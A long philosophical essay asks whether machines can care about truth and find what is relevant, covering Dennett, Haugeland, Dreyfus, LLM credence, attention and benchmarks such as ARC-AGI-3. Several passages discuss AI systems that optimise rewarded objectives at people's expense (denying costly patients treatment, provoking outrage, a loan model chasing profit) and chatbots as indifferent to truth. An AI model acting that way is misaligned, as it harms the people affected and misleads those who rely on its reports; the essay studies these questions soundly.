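A developer could fix that fault by having the chatbot keep a record of the people it has advised and send them corrections. Philosophers who see no difference in principle between people and machines expect other shortcomings to be similar. They think that anything machines lack is a form of organisation, which engineers might one day supply. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the name "cognition thesis" for the general idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are suitably arranged. Researchers who began by looking for cognition in apes and birds now also look for it in bees, octopuses and even slime moulds, which have no neurons.

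This leaves open what the right arrangement is and whether a machine with it would care about truth. It also doesn't answer the objection that a machine's states are about things only because people designed or interpreted them that way. Daniel Dennett replied that human mental states aren't intrinsically about anything either.

### The drinks machine and the robot

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) returns to the drinks machine that is built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had told Dennett that such examples were irrelevant to the mind, since everybody agrees that a machine's states are about things only because people use them that way. Dennett wanted to show that the example was relevant because people's thoughts are about things in no deeper sense than the machine's states are.

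On Dennett's view, whether the machine correctly recognises its first quarter-balboa or mistakes it for a quarter depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then it got the coin right, since accepting them is now its function. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon put the machine to use. Dennett imagines that the machine arrives with a counter already at 1,435,792 from its use in America, but this "memory" doesn't settle what the next coin counts as, and neither does anything else inside the machine.

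Few people object to this conclusion about a drinks machine. To extend it to people, Dennett asks you to suppose that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You will lie in a hibernation capsule until 2401, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed shelter, but somebody might decide to put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around. It has to find energy and avoid danger, and because you will be asleep, it has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, so yours must compete or form alliances with them. It will need to keep track of its own internal states. It may take on projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

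Believers in original intentionality have to say that the robot's purposes are all borrowed from yours, because you built it to keep you alive while you sleep. Dennett replies that, by the same reasoning, our purposes are borrowed too, because we exist to preserve our genes. He follows the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described organisms as survival machines for their genes.

The obvious objection is that genes have no purposes, so they can't be the source of any. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection represents nothing, but he thinks selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, so their purpose is pumping. He thinks a thought gets its meaning similarly, from its role in a larger scheme of purposes that goes back to selection.

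Dennett accepts that this makes some questions about meaning unanswerable. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that its eye wrongly signaled a fly, or that it correctly signaled a dark moving patch and the mistake came later. If both accounts fit the eye's function equally well, neither is the true one. He says the same about people. In his example, a tribe has a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. Then a visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. Dennett thinks nothing about them settles whether this is a mistake, at least until somebody teaches them chemistry.

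One could accept all this biology and still distinguish original from derived intentionality. If original intentionality is intentionality that doesn't come from an interpreter or designer, then ours is original, because selection is neither. But this doesn't show that machines in general lack it. Fred Dretske, another of the philosophers Dennett criticises, thought that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when first switched on. A robot that had spent a century learning from its mistakes would presumably qualify.

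### Haugeland's best answer

Dennett counted Haugeland as an ally. But Haugeland later tied original intentionality to taking responsibility for getting things right, which gives him a better answer than Fodor's. He can grant that all human purposes began as borrowed ones, because what matters is what a creature can do with its purposes afterwards. A woman who inherits her father's pharmacy may run it out of habit or come to care about it, and we can't tell which from the inheritance alone. Dennett himself says that people can learn to ignore the goal evolution built them for and work out their own idea of the highest good.

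Haugeland could also say that selection provides the wrong kind of standard. Many animals have nerve circuits that respond to shapes with vertical symmetry. Dennett reports a suggestion that these circuits exist because, in nature, little except an animal facing you looks vertically symmetrical. The circuits give false alarms, but these matter less than noticing a predator quickly. A chemist may want to correct a false result even if it does no harm, whereas the animal has no reason to make its detector more accurate than it needs to be.

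Haugeland can also explain how the chemistry lesson changes the people who say "glug". They learn to insist that methane and acetylene are different gases and to worry when a sample seems to be both. Once they hold themselves to that standard, they can be wrong about which gas is in the bottle. So concern for truth still helps explain how they can be wrong, even if Dennett is right about where our purposes come from.

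However, this answer means that Haugeland can no longer dismiss a machine for having been designed. Dennett's robot can learn from its errors and can even give up its mission. Its organisation and behaviour would determine whether it could also take responsibility for its beliefs, which is a question Dennett would have been content to argue about.

### What a credit score means

According to teleological theories of content, a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and it is wrong when it fails to perform that function. The function may come from natural selection, learning or a designer. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) applies this approach and others to an imaginary credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, and she wants to know what makes that number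 a judgement about her credit. The bank shows her the program's network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help her.

Cappelen and Dever answer by pointing to how people trained SmartCredit. The program received millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and adjusted its connections until its scores came close to theirs. With different training data, the same network might have judged people's politics or guessed their favourite films. They compare this with Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist can still talk about him, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since his parents chose it. Similarly, SmartCredit's output can be about credit risk because of its training, even if nothing in its present workings looks like a definition of risk.

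They also use function to explain how SmartCredit can attribute high risk to Lucie, which takes more than mentioning her and mentioning risk. On the theory they explore, a state is an attribution because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Hanks, in which trainers add sugar to TNT to teach wasps to find explosives. By flying to an object, a wasp classifies it as something that smells of TNT, although it has no words for this.

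But attributing a property to something need not involve any commitment. You can picture your front door as red without believing that it is. Scott Soames concludes that commitment is something extra, while Hanks thinks that attributing a property already involves it. Cappelen and Dever don't settle this, and say they are not endorsing any of the theories they adapt. A teleological account might explain commitment the same way it explains content. The function of a belief that there is a bear outside is to make you act as though there were one, and a daydream about a bear has no such function.

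Another of their examples shows that what counts as a mistake depends on the choice of reward. A programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default. She then starts scoring it by how much money its mistakes cost, and it begins to make more mistakes about who will default. But if its job is now to detect costly defaults, these may not be mistakes, just as a change of purpose turned the drinks machine's errors into successes in Panama. Finally, she rewards the system according to the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, but nobody can say any longer what its approval of a loan means.

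A loan officer in the same position could object that the new targets were misleading the bank about its customers. Nothing in the story suggests that the program could object, because whatever the programmer rewards becomes its standard. Cappelen and Dever also choose the interpretation of a program that would give its interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible rule for a bank, but it makes the program's meaning depend on other people's interests, as defenders of the gap had already said. The book sets aside whether a machine could really have a mind.

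The two philosophers have since become much bolder. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires. They argue that observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to it at once. This resembles Haugeland's chess test, which he thought an object could pass without understanding anything about embarrassment or guilt. An interpretation may also succeed partly because people tend to see chatbots as human.

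### Which language models have beliefs

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to assess. They assume that language models have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Beliefs differ from other representations in having truth as their standard of correctness. If you are not head chef at a French restaurant, it is no mistake to imagine that you are, but it is a mistake to believe it, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen.

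In Hofweber and colleagues' view, a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this standard. It may build up a picture of the world because this helps it predict what people write. But the picture's purpose is still prediction, so a simpler and less accurate one would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. They conclude that such a model is arational, like a toaster, which means that it is neither rational nor irrational because the norms of rational belief don't apply to it.

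If people train a model further by rewarding truthful answers, being true may become part of what its internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. Giving the model a camera might have the same effect, and so might training it on texts that somebody chose for their truth, though it isn't enough for the texts to happen to be true. So two models could give the same answer about the boiling point of water even though only one of them has a belief about it.

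If a model has beliefs, they ought not to contradict one another. The paper also gives a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. A researcher asks, "Is it the case that *p*?", and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to all the replies that agree, *as*(*p*), and to all those that disagree, *ds*(*p*). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

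Suppose a researcher asks a model whether water boils at 90°C at 3,000 metres. The model gives a probability of 0.48 to replies like "yes", 0.32 to replies like "no" and 0.20 to evasions. Leaving out the evasions, its credence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. The researcher then asks whether it is the case that water does *not* boil at 90°C there, and the model's credence is also 0.6. The two credences add up to 1.2, although the two claims can't both be true.

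Hofweber and colleagues use a result by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why this is a fault in anything that aims at truth. We can measure the inaccuracy of the two credences by squaring each one's distance from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one) and adding the results. With both credences at 0.6, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever claim is true. If the model lowered both to 0.5, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so it would be more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that, for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, another set obeys them and is more accurate whatever the facts are.

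However, a model that makes this mistake may not be irrational. It also learned to predict text by people who contradict one another, and its two credences may accurately reflect their disagreement. Hofweber and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has violated one norm or followed another.

They also admit that raters can reward only answers they believe are true. If a state's function depends on what earned a reward, a chatbot's states may aim at approval, much as the loan program's came to aim at the bank's health. But parents and teachers can likewise correct only what they think is false. If children's beliefs can still aim at truth, we need a further reason to say that a model's can't.

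If this account is right, it counts against the premise that answerability requires concern for truth. A belief would be answerable to the world because of its function, even if the believer didn't mind being wrong, just as a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if nobody minds. Haugeland could reply that the belief would then be answerable only in the thin sense that a thermometer is.

The paper's own limits give that reply some support. Hofweber and colleagues say that norms for changing one's beliefs over time don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model and because retraining changes it from the outside. This now seems too strict. When a user tells a chatbot that the kettle is on a mountain, the message looks a lot like evidence, and an agent that runs a test and reads the result has gathered evidence itself. But the paper is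 right to treat consistency and revision separately, because a system could have perfectly consistent beliefs without ever checking them, and we would hardly say that such a system cared about truth.

### Applying a test evenly to people and machines

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), Hauser and Rapaport debate an argument that Larry Hauser presented at a conference in 1991. Hauser argued that calculating is thinking and his pocket calculator calculates, so his pocket calculator thinks. Nearly everyone rejects the conclusion, so he asks what test of thinking the calculator fails. He insists that any test must also apply to people. A test is no good if it would show that people don't think, or that we could never tell whether they do.

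Hauser argues that several familiar tests fail this requirement. We can't observe consciousness in anyone but ourselves. Free will is no easier to observe, and we are surer that people think than we are of any theory of free will. Dretske had suggested that words mean something to us because perception causally links them to the things they stand for. But Helen Keller was blind and deaf, and Hauser finds it absurd to suppose that most of the words in her books meant little or nothing to her. The word "two" also means something to us, though nobody can see or touch the number.

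Hauser takes more seriously the idea that a thinker needs many connected abilities, but he asks how many it needs and why. If his laptop ran the calculator's program, it would be odd to say that only the laptop was calculating, merely because it could also do other things.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist, accepts that the calculator thinks in a minimal sense, in which a thing thinks if it does at least one of the things we count as thinking, and he finds this unsurprising. In a maximal sense, which requires something like the full range of human mental abilities, the calculator doesn't think. Hauser replies that Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense.

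Hauser may be right about the word "think", but Rapaport's distinction matters more to the question of understanding, because a calculator can get every sum right without knowing what a sum is. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett credits the mathematician Alan Turing with the insight that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. He thinks this helps explain how evolution could produce creatures like us, who understand, out of processes that don't, and he doesn't treat it as a limit on what could be built from such machines.

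We can apply Hauser's rule to caring. Suppose somebody says that you can't understand a sum unless you care whether the answer is right. A teenager who rushes through his homework to get to a football match fails this test, though he may understand the sums perfectly well. A better test would require only that he care about getting something right. He passes that one, because he cares whether his team won and would not be satisfied with a false report that it had. People pass this version of the test and pocket calculators don't, even when we apply it equally to both.

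So Hauser's rule doesn't show that there is no gap, but it does require anyone who thinks machines can't care to explain how we know that people do. We know this mostly from what people say and do.

### A functional definition of concern for truth

A functionalist could define concern for truth by this kind of conduct. On such a definition, a system cares about the truth of some matter if it has a state that leads it to do four things:

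1. It looks for evidence against its own view, even when nobody has asked it to.
2. It gives up other things it is pursuing for the sake of accuracy.
3. It stands by a claim when people press it to change its mind without giving a reason.
4. It withdraws a claim when somebody shows that it is false, or when it discovers this for itself.

The last condition is close to a rule that Cappelen and Dever quote from the philosopher John MacFarlane, that someone who asserts a claim undertakes to withdraw it if it turns out to be untrue. A program could easily meet this condition alone by giving in to every complaint, though it would then withdraw its true claims too. It could also stand by its claims under any pressure if it never gave in. To meet both conditions, a system has to respond differently to a user who is merely annoyed and to one who mentions the altitude.

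Functionalists don't have to say that every system that behaves in these ways cares about truth, because a programmer might have written a separate routine for each kind of conduct. The definition therefore requires a single state that produces all four kinds, even in situations that nobody prepared the system for. The conduct must also continue when accuracy no longer benefits the system. Otherwise the definition would include the kettle manufacturer who corrects his figures only to keep his customers. Experiments would have to determine whether any existing system meets these conditions.

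The condition about giving things up may seem to assume what functionalists need to prove. If a chatbot spends an extra hour checking an answer, its owner pays for the electricity, and it is unclear that the chatbot has given up anything. But suppose a robot has to reach its charger before dark. On the way, it detects that two of its thermometers disagree, and it stops to find out which is wrong, although this may leave it stranded. It has given up some of its chance of recharging to get a temperature right. Functionalists can say that giving something up amounts to no more than this, and that people who make sacrifices to be accurate are likewise giving up one thing they pursue for another.

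Opponents of functionalism will say that running out of power isn't bad for the robot, whatever the robot does to avoid it. If they're right, a system can do everything on the list without having a stake. Functionalists would conclude that concern for truth doesn't require a stake in that sense.

### Whether the missing part is feeling

Somebody might still say that a machine that met the whole definition didn't give a damn, perhaps meaning that it had no emotions about being wrong. But strong feelings about error can't be what the machine is missing. Suppose one chemist feels sick whenever she makes a mistake, and so avoids checking her results, while another is hardly ever upset but repeats every measurement and publishes her corrections. The calm chemist seems to have more concern for truth.

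The calm chemist is conscious, however, and the machine might have no experiences at all. Hauser thinks Searle's objection to computers comes down to consciousness. Searle said that a computer's symbols mean something to us and nothing to the computer. Hauser argues that if Searle can't name any outward sign that a symbol means something to a system, he is only saying that the computer isn't conscious. We can say much the same to someone who claims that nothing matters to a machine. If they name an outward sign of things mattering, perhaps a machine could show it, and if they say no outward sign would be enough, they seem to be talking about consciousness.

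One way out of this dilemma is to say that caring depends on a public fact about a system other than its behaviour, such as how it came to exist, whether it maintains its own body, or whether people hold it responsible for what it says. But a candle flame maintains itself, and villagers can blame a weathervane, and neither fact makes anything matter to them. We might explain the difference between a flame and a hungry dog by saying that the dog feels its hunger, but that is again a claim about consciousness.

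Hauser and Rapaport both deny that consciousness is a suitable test for thinking. Rapaport holds that the way experiences feel is a side-effect of how a particular mind is built, and that a differently built mind might think without it. If he is right, and the same is true of caring, then a machine that met the functional definition would care about truth even if it felt nothing. Others will insist that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Even they should accept that feeling isn't enough for concern for truth, since a dog may feel a great deal without being interested in facts such as the boiling point of water.

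Anyone who takes this second view also needs a new argument that understanding requires caring. Haugeland argued that scientists must refuse to tolerate conflicting results, but a machine that met the functional definition would refuse too. It would stop when its thermometers disagreed, look for the fault, and give up the law if the fault wasn't in the thermometers. If the machine felt nothing while doing this, it is hard to see which mistakes a feeling would have helped it find.

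## Whether a system can find what is relevant without a stake

A machine that stops when two thermometers disagree must first pick out that disagreement from everything else its sensors report. Those who think nothing can be relevant to a system without a stake expect such a system to fail at this first step. If they are right, we should be able to see it make mistakes.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation, illustrated the problem of relevance with a short story (Bar-Hillel 1959). A boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a fountain pen or an enclosure for small children, and most other languages have a separate word for each, so a translator has to choose. People choose the enclosure at once, since a toy box wouldn't fit in a fountain pen. The published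 version is *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

In Pagondiotis and Haugeland's interview, Haugeland used the sentence to explain why storing facts isn't enough. A program can easily store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it also has to work out that size is what matters here. Suppose it has twenty facts each about boxes, fountain pens and play pens, and needs three of them together to tell which kind of pen is meant. Sixty facts make 34,220 combinations of three. Haugeland then added a sentence before it, "They never found the microfilm." Now the box may be tiny, and a fountain pen would be a good place to hide it. With twenty facts about microfilm as well, there are 1,581,580 combinations of four. A short story that mentions fifty things would give the program a thousand facts, and over 41 billion combinations of four.

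A fast computer could list every combination of facts, but it would still need some way to recognise the one that settles the matter. Most combinations are useless, such as one that pairs the fact that boxes stack with the fact that fountain pens leak. The program also has to work without anybody telling it that four facts will be enough.

Heylighen (2026) calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, and that a chatbot writing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Nobody finds a good move or answer by examining every candidate, but this doesn't show that finding one requires a stake. Chess programs beat world champions while ignoring nearly all of those sequences, and hardly anyone thinks the programs care about winning.

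Haugeland called early AI's results on relevance "never better than dismal", though he knew of no proof that the problem was unsolvable. He thought researchers' neglect of perception and practical skill was more telling.

### Dreyfus on bodies and concerns

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught Heidegger's philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, thought he could explain the poor results. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes a proposal by Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, that programmers write descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party. Each description, or "frame", would list only the facts that normally matter in that situation. Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, another to choose that frame, and so on. Programmers avoided this regress by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations with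 so few features that they could decide beforehand which ones might be relevant.

Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress in a different way, because they are already involved in a situation and don't have to look for a description of it. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of her classroom and attends to the marks on the blackboard. When the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. Experience has changed how the room looks to her, so she never has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't let in any air.

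Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits for a mechanism. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, connections in its brain strengthen according to how well the food met its need. On Freeman's model, when the rabbit next meets a similar smell, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern reflects what such smells have meant for the rabbit, such as something to eat, so the rabbit doesn't first identify the object and then work out whether it matters.

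Dreyfus hoped that this could explain even his hardest example. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or the jockey's recent fight with the owner, may also matter. Experienced gamblers recognize such facts as relevant when they come across them, though nobody could list them all in advance. Dreyfus admitted that this ability "seems magical", but he thought the mystery would go away once we understood how learning changes what stands out.

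What stands out to people also depends on their size, ways of moving, desires, pains, and culture. Dreyfus concluded that a model of the brain wouldn't be enough to make a computer act intelligently in our world. Programmers would also have to add a detailed model of a body like ours, with motivations like ours, and he thought they had no chance of succeeding.

Dreyfus makes a good case that experience has to shape a system so that relevant things stand out without a search, but it is less clear that the system's own needs must do the shaping. Freeman had already programmed his model on a computer, and Dreyfus suggested in a note that it should also use reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. A reward in a computer is just a number. If a number can shape what stands out to a system, then a need such as hunger isn't required.

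The racing example also suggests that needs matter less than Dreyfus thought. A gambler who has bet her rent should take the goldenrod into account, and so should a bored clerk filling in a betting slip for a friend. Once somebody has asked which horse will win, the facts about horses and flowers determine what is relevant to the answer. A stake may explain why anyone asks the question, so a system that gets its questions from other people might not need one.

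### How attention weights words

Modern language models deal with the box and the pen without searching through facts. They are transformers, a kind of network built around an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To find out how much an earlier word should affect the current one, it multiplies each number in the current word's query by the matching number in the earlier word's key, and adds up the results. The full formula, as Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives it, is:

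Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is how many numbers each key contains. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the network has reached "pen" in "The toy box was in the pen". To keep the example small, consider only three of the earlier words, and let each key contain four numbers, so √*d* is 2. Each value will be a single number, positive if the word suggests an enclosure and negative if it suggests a writing instrument. The numbers are invented:

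| Earlier word | Score | Score divided by 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| box | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.67, so the network treats "pen" as an enclosure. If the sentence were "The ink cartridge was in the pen", with the same scores but values of −0.9 for "ink" and −0.6 for "cartridge", the total would be −0.75, and the network would treat "pen" as something to write with.

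The network does this calculation without looking up the size of a box. Training has adjusted its parameters so that the words most useful for predicting similar texts get the largest weights. One round of attention compares about half a million pairs of words in a thousand-word text. A real model runs many rounds, but the work grows only with the square of the text's length. Later rounds use the results of earlier ones, so several words can have a joint effect without the network listing every combination.

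Attention also avoids Dreyfus's regress, as Shakeri accepts even though he writes in Dreyfus's tradition. The network doesn't have to choose a frame before it computes the weights, because it uses the same parameters for a birthday party and a horse race. In this respect it is more like Freeman's rabbit than Minsky's program. But the rabbit learns from every sniff, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

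To explain why the weights favour what matters to people, Heylighen describes values as "relevance filters". An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background, and a bitter taste makes it spit out a poisonous berry. People's values filter what they write in the same way, so a model that learns to continue their texts learns what they tend to find relevant. Heylighen says that such a model has acquired preferences but no inherent values, because it doesn't have to keep itself alive.

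Heylighen thinks that a system with no values at all would be overwhelmed by possibilities. But if a language model can take its values from text, it can have values without having a stake of its own, and only the people who wrote the text needed one.

### Sentences, routes and kiwis

The Winograd Schema Challenge uses ambiguities like those in Bar-Hillel's sentence and Haugeland's about the raincoat. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, and guessing is right half the time. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues write that by 2019 several systems scored better than 90%, after further training on problems of this kind. So a system can find the fact relevant to a sentence like Bar-Hillel's without a stake. But the test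 is narrow, since each sentence contains both possible answers.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) set a longer task in which each model had to act as a city guide and plan a route to the library, given ten facts about the city. Some facts might affect the route, such as a building that could collapse at any moment, while others probably wouldn't, such as the mimosa in bloom in a park. The model had to say which facts mattered, and then revise its route to account for construction work and a request to visit a museum afterwards. Oka gave this prompt five times to each of 13 models or model versions. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 53.6 points out of 60. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41.0, and the smallest version of Llama 3.2 averaged 2.6.

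These scores are weak evidence. The only grader was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested and gave its own answers the second-highest average. Some points were for clear explanations, which a model can provide without being good at finding what matters. Oka had also put everything relevant on a list of ten items, so Dreyfus could fairly call the city a micro-world. A real guide would have to notice the unsafe building among thousands of other things. The second task, on symbol grounding (how words get their meaning), asked about an imaginary object called a "kluben". Models generally scored higher on it, with o3 averaging 56.6, but inventing a story about a warm, soft object has little to do with relevance.

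Another kind of test adds an irrelevant fact to a school arithmetic problem. In an example from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many he has, but some models subtracted the five. Accuracy on such problems fell for every model, by about 65 percentage points in the worst case and by less than 20 for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time.

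A system with no stake would be expected to make this mistake, but pupils may make it too if they have learned that every number in a textbook problem is there for a reason, and the remedy for them is more varied problems. The spread between models also counts against explaining the mistake by the lack of a stake, since o1-preview had no more at stake than the others. The models date from 2024, so we can learn little about current ones from the results.

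### Games without instructions

The hardest of these tests for a system that relies on human text is probably *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game appears on a 64 × 64 grid. Players get no instructions and only sparse feedback (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026), so they have to discover how the game works and what its goal is by interacting with it (*Schema*, 2026). This includes finding out which shapes matter and which are decoration.

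The score rewards players who find this out quickly. For each level, it divides a baseline number of actions, taken from people playing the game for the first time, by the player's number of actions, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, although people could solve every game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects models to the games for like-for-like comparisons. If a model completed every level with the same efficiency, a score of 0.50% would mean it took about fourteen times as many actions as the human baseline, and 62.7% would mean it took about a quarter more than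 the baseline.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. These features affect which parts of the earlier play the model can still access, so they may help it find what is relevant. If so, engineers improved the result by changing how the system stores and selects information, without giving it anything to lose.

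Some of the models' early difficulty with the games may have had little to do with relevance. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, in which people were no longer more efficient than the models. The text versions couldn't reproduce all of the spatial puzzles, so the comparison isn't exact. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 more to perception than to planning. If the models couldn't see the games well, their low scores in the spring were not good evidence that finding what is relevant requires a stake.

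Players also know from the start that they are in a game, that it has levels to complete, and what actions they can take. *VISTA* (2026), a harness from a different group of researchers, gives the model more help by prompting it to finish in as few actions as possible, to keep revising its picture of the game, and to say what it expects before each move. A woman who comes home to an open front door doesn't know that there is a puzzle to solve, or that it has a solution. Someone who thinks that only living things face the problem of relevance could therefore say that even these games are small worlds.

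That is a fair point about the games, but it is weaker than the original claim, which was that a system with no stake couldn't find what matters in unfamiliar surroundings. Astra can do this in games whose rules nobody has explained, at least when it already has the general aim of winning.

### Relevance that nobody cares about

Shakeri accepts that machines perform well and thinks Dreyfus was too sceptical about what engineers could achieve, but he thinks their success doesn't affect the philosophical point. On his account, attention determines what is relevant by multiplying numbers, without caring about it. A model can assign 60% probability to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment rather than probability.

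Shakeri says that the absence of care is "genuinely explanatory" of certain failures, so his claim is about more than what is missing inside the machine. If it were only about that, it would predict no mistakes, and no test of relevance could count for or against it. He gives three examples of these failures. A program for allocating medical treatment cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. A policing program maximises arrests by sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already police too heavily. A recommendation program keeps people clicking by provoking outrage. He thinks none of these programs can recognise that it has the wrong objective, because nothing matters to it.

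A simpler explanation is that a program given only diagnoses and costs has no information about why abandoning expensive patients might be wrong. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people object to doing that, and if Heylighen is right, it will tend to reproduce their objections. If one program objects and the other doesn't, the absence of care can't explain the difference, because on Shakeri's view neither program cares.

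Shakeri says he is describing what kind of thing is prone to these failures, not offering a rival to the usual explanations, such as badly chosen objectives. He also concedes that people and institutions often pursue bad objectives. But he thinks a manager who imposes a harmful work schedule may feel uneasy and so come to question it, while current AI systems can only optimise the objectives people give them.

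Researchers could test this by giving a system a harmful objective, without hinting that anything is wrong, and seeing whether it objects. Shakeri might say that a system that objected was only optimising some other objective, which rewarded objections. But if he said that about every objection, his view would no longer predict any failure.

Shakeri's best evidence that relevance requires caring is an example he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, of patients with prefrontal brain damage who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Sutskever compares emotion to a value function, the part of a reinforcement-learning system that estimates how promising a situation is. Shakeri replies that a machine's value function cuts down the search as emotion does, but lacks emotion's substance. He thereby concedes the point at issue, because cutting down the search is what the problem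 of relevance requires. The patients show that people use feeling to cut down the search, but their cases don't rule out other ways of doing it.

Shakeri's firmest prediction is that more data or larger networks won't, in principle, prevent errors like the three-legged trousers some image generators have drawn. He cites Kamb and Ganguli (2024), who found that certain generators assemble images from small patches that fit their neighbours but may not add up to a sensible whole. In his view, generators make these errors because they have no world in which trousers are for wearing. He would be wrong if generators that still cared about nothing learned to draw new kinds of clothing on people in unusual positions, with the right number of legs, because this would show that they didn't need to care to avoid such errors.

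### Results that would favour each side

Those who think relevance requires a stake should look for failures that further training doesn't remove. Such failures are most likely where human texts offer little guidance. Researchers could, for example, simulate a farm on an imaginary planet with its own chemistry, crops and diseases. A model would have to keep the farm going for a year without being told which of a thousand measurements to watch. If people learned to run the farm but larger and larger models kept failing, that would give the view some support.

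Poor perception or too little practice could also cause that result. A better experiment would give two robots the same model and training, but let one of them run down and stop for good unless it kept the farm productive. If only that robot learned what to watch, it would be hard to deny that having something to lose made a difference. But if a reward signal worked just as well, the robot's vulnerability would not have helped it find what is relevant.

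Those who think a stake is unnecessary could turn Dreyfus's horse-racing example into a test. Researchers could hide a note about the goldenrod allergy in a thousand pages of stable records, mention in a separate file that goldenrod is in flower beside the track, and ask a model only which horse to back. One success would prove little, since the model might have read Dreyfus. But if it noticed many newly invented facts of this kind about as often as experienced gamblers do, without hundreds of false alarms, it would have the ability that Dreyfus called magical.

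In both experiments, people still choose the task. Researchers could also put a model on the farm with no task and see whether it found anything worth doing. If it did nothing, that might be because nothing mattered to it, or because its developers had trained it to wait for a request, as most models are trained to do. Researchers would need to test a model without that training before attributing the inaction to the lack of a stake.

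## Whether present systems show concern for truth

A model could run an imaginary farm for a year and still not care whether its reports about the crops were true. Harry Frankfurt, who described caring about something as being invested in it, also described indifference to truth in people. His "On Bullshit" (1986) distinguishes the liar, who needs some idea of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from the bullshitter, who is indifferent to it. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone works underwater. A lying salesman believes that it doesn't and says that it does. A bullshitting salesman says that it does because this sells phones, and he has never wondered whether the claim is true, though it may be.

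In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Bullshit*, the three distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also intends to mislead people about his aims. It is easier to argue that a chatbot produces soft bullshit, because that doesn't require showing that the chatbot intends anything.

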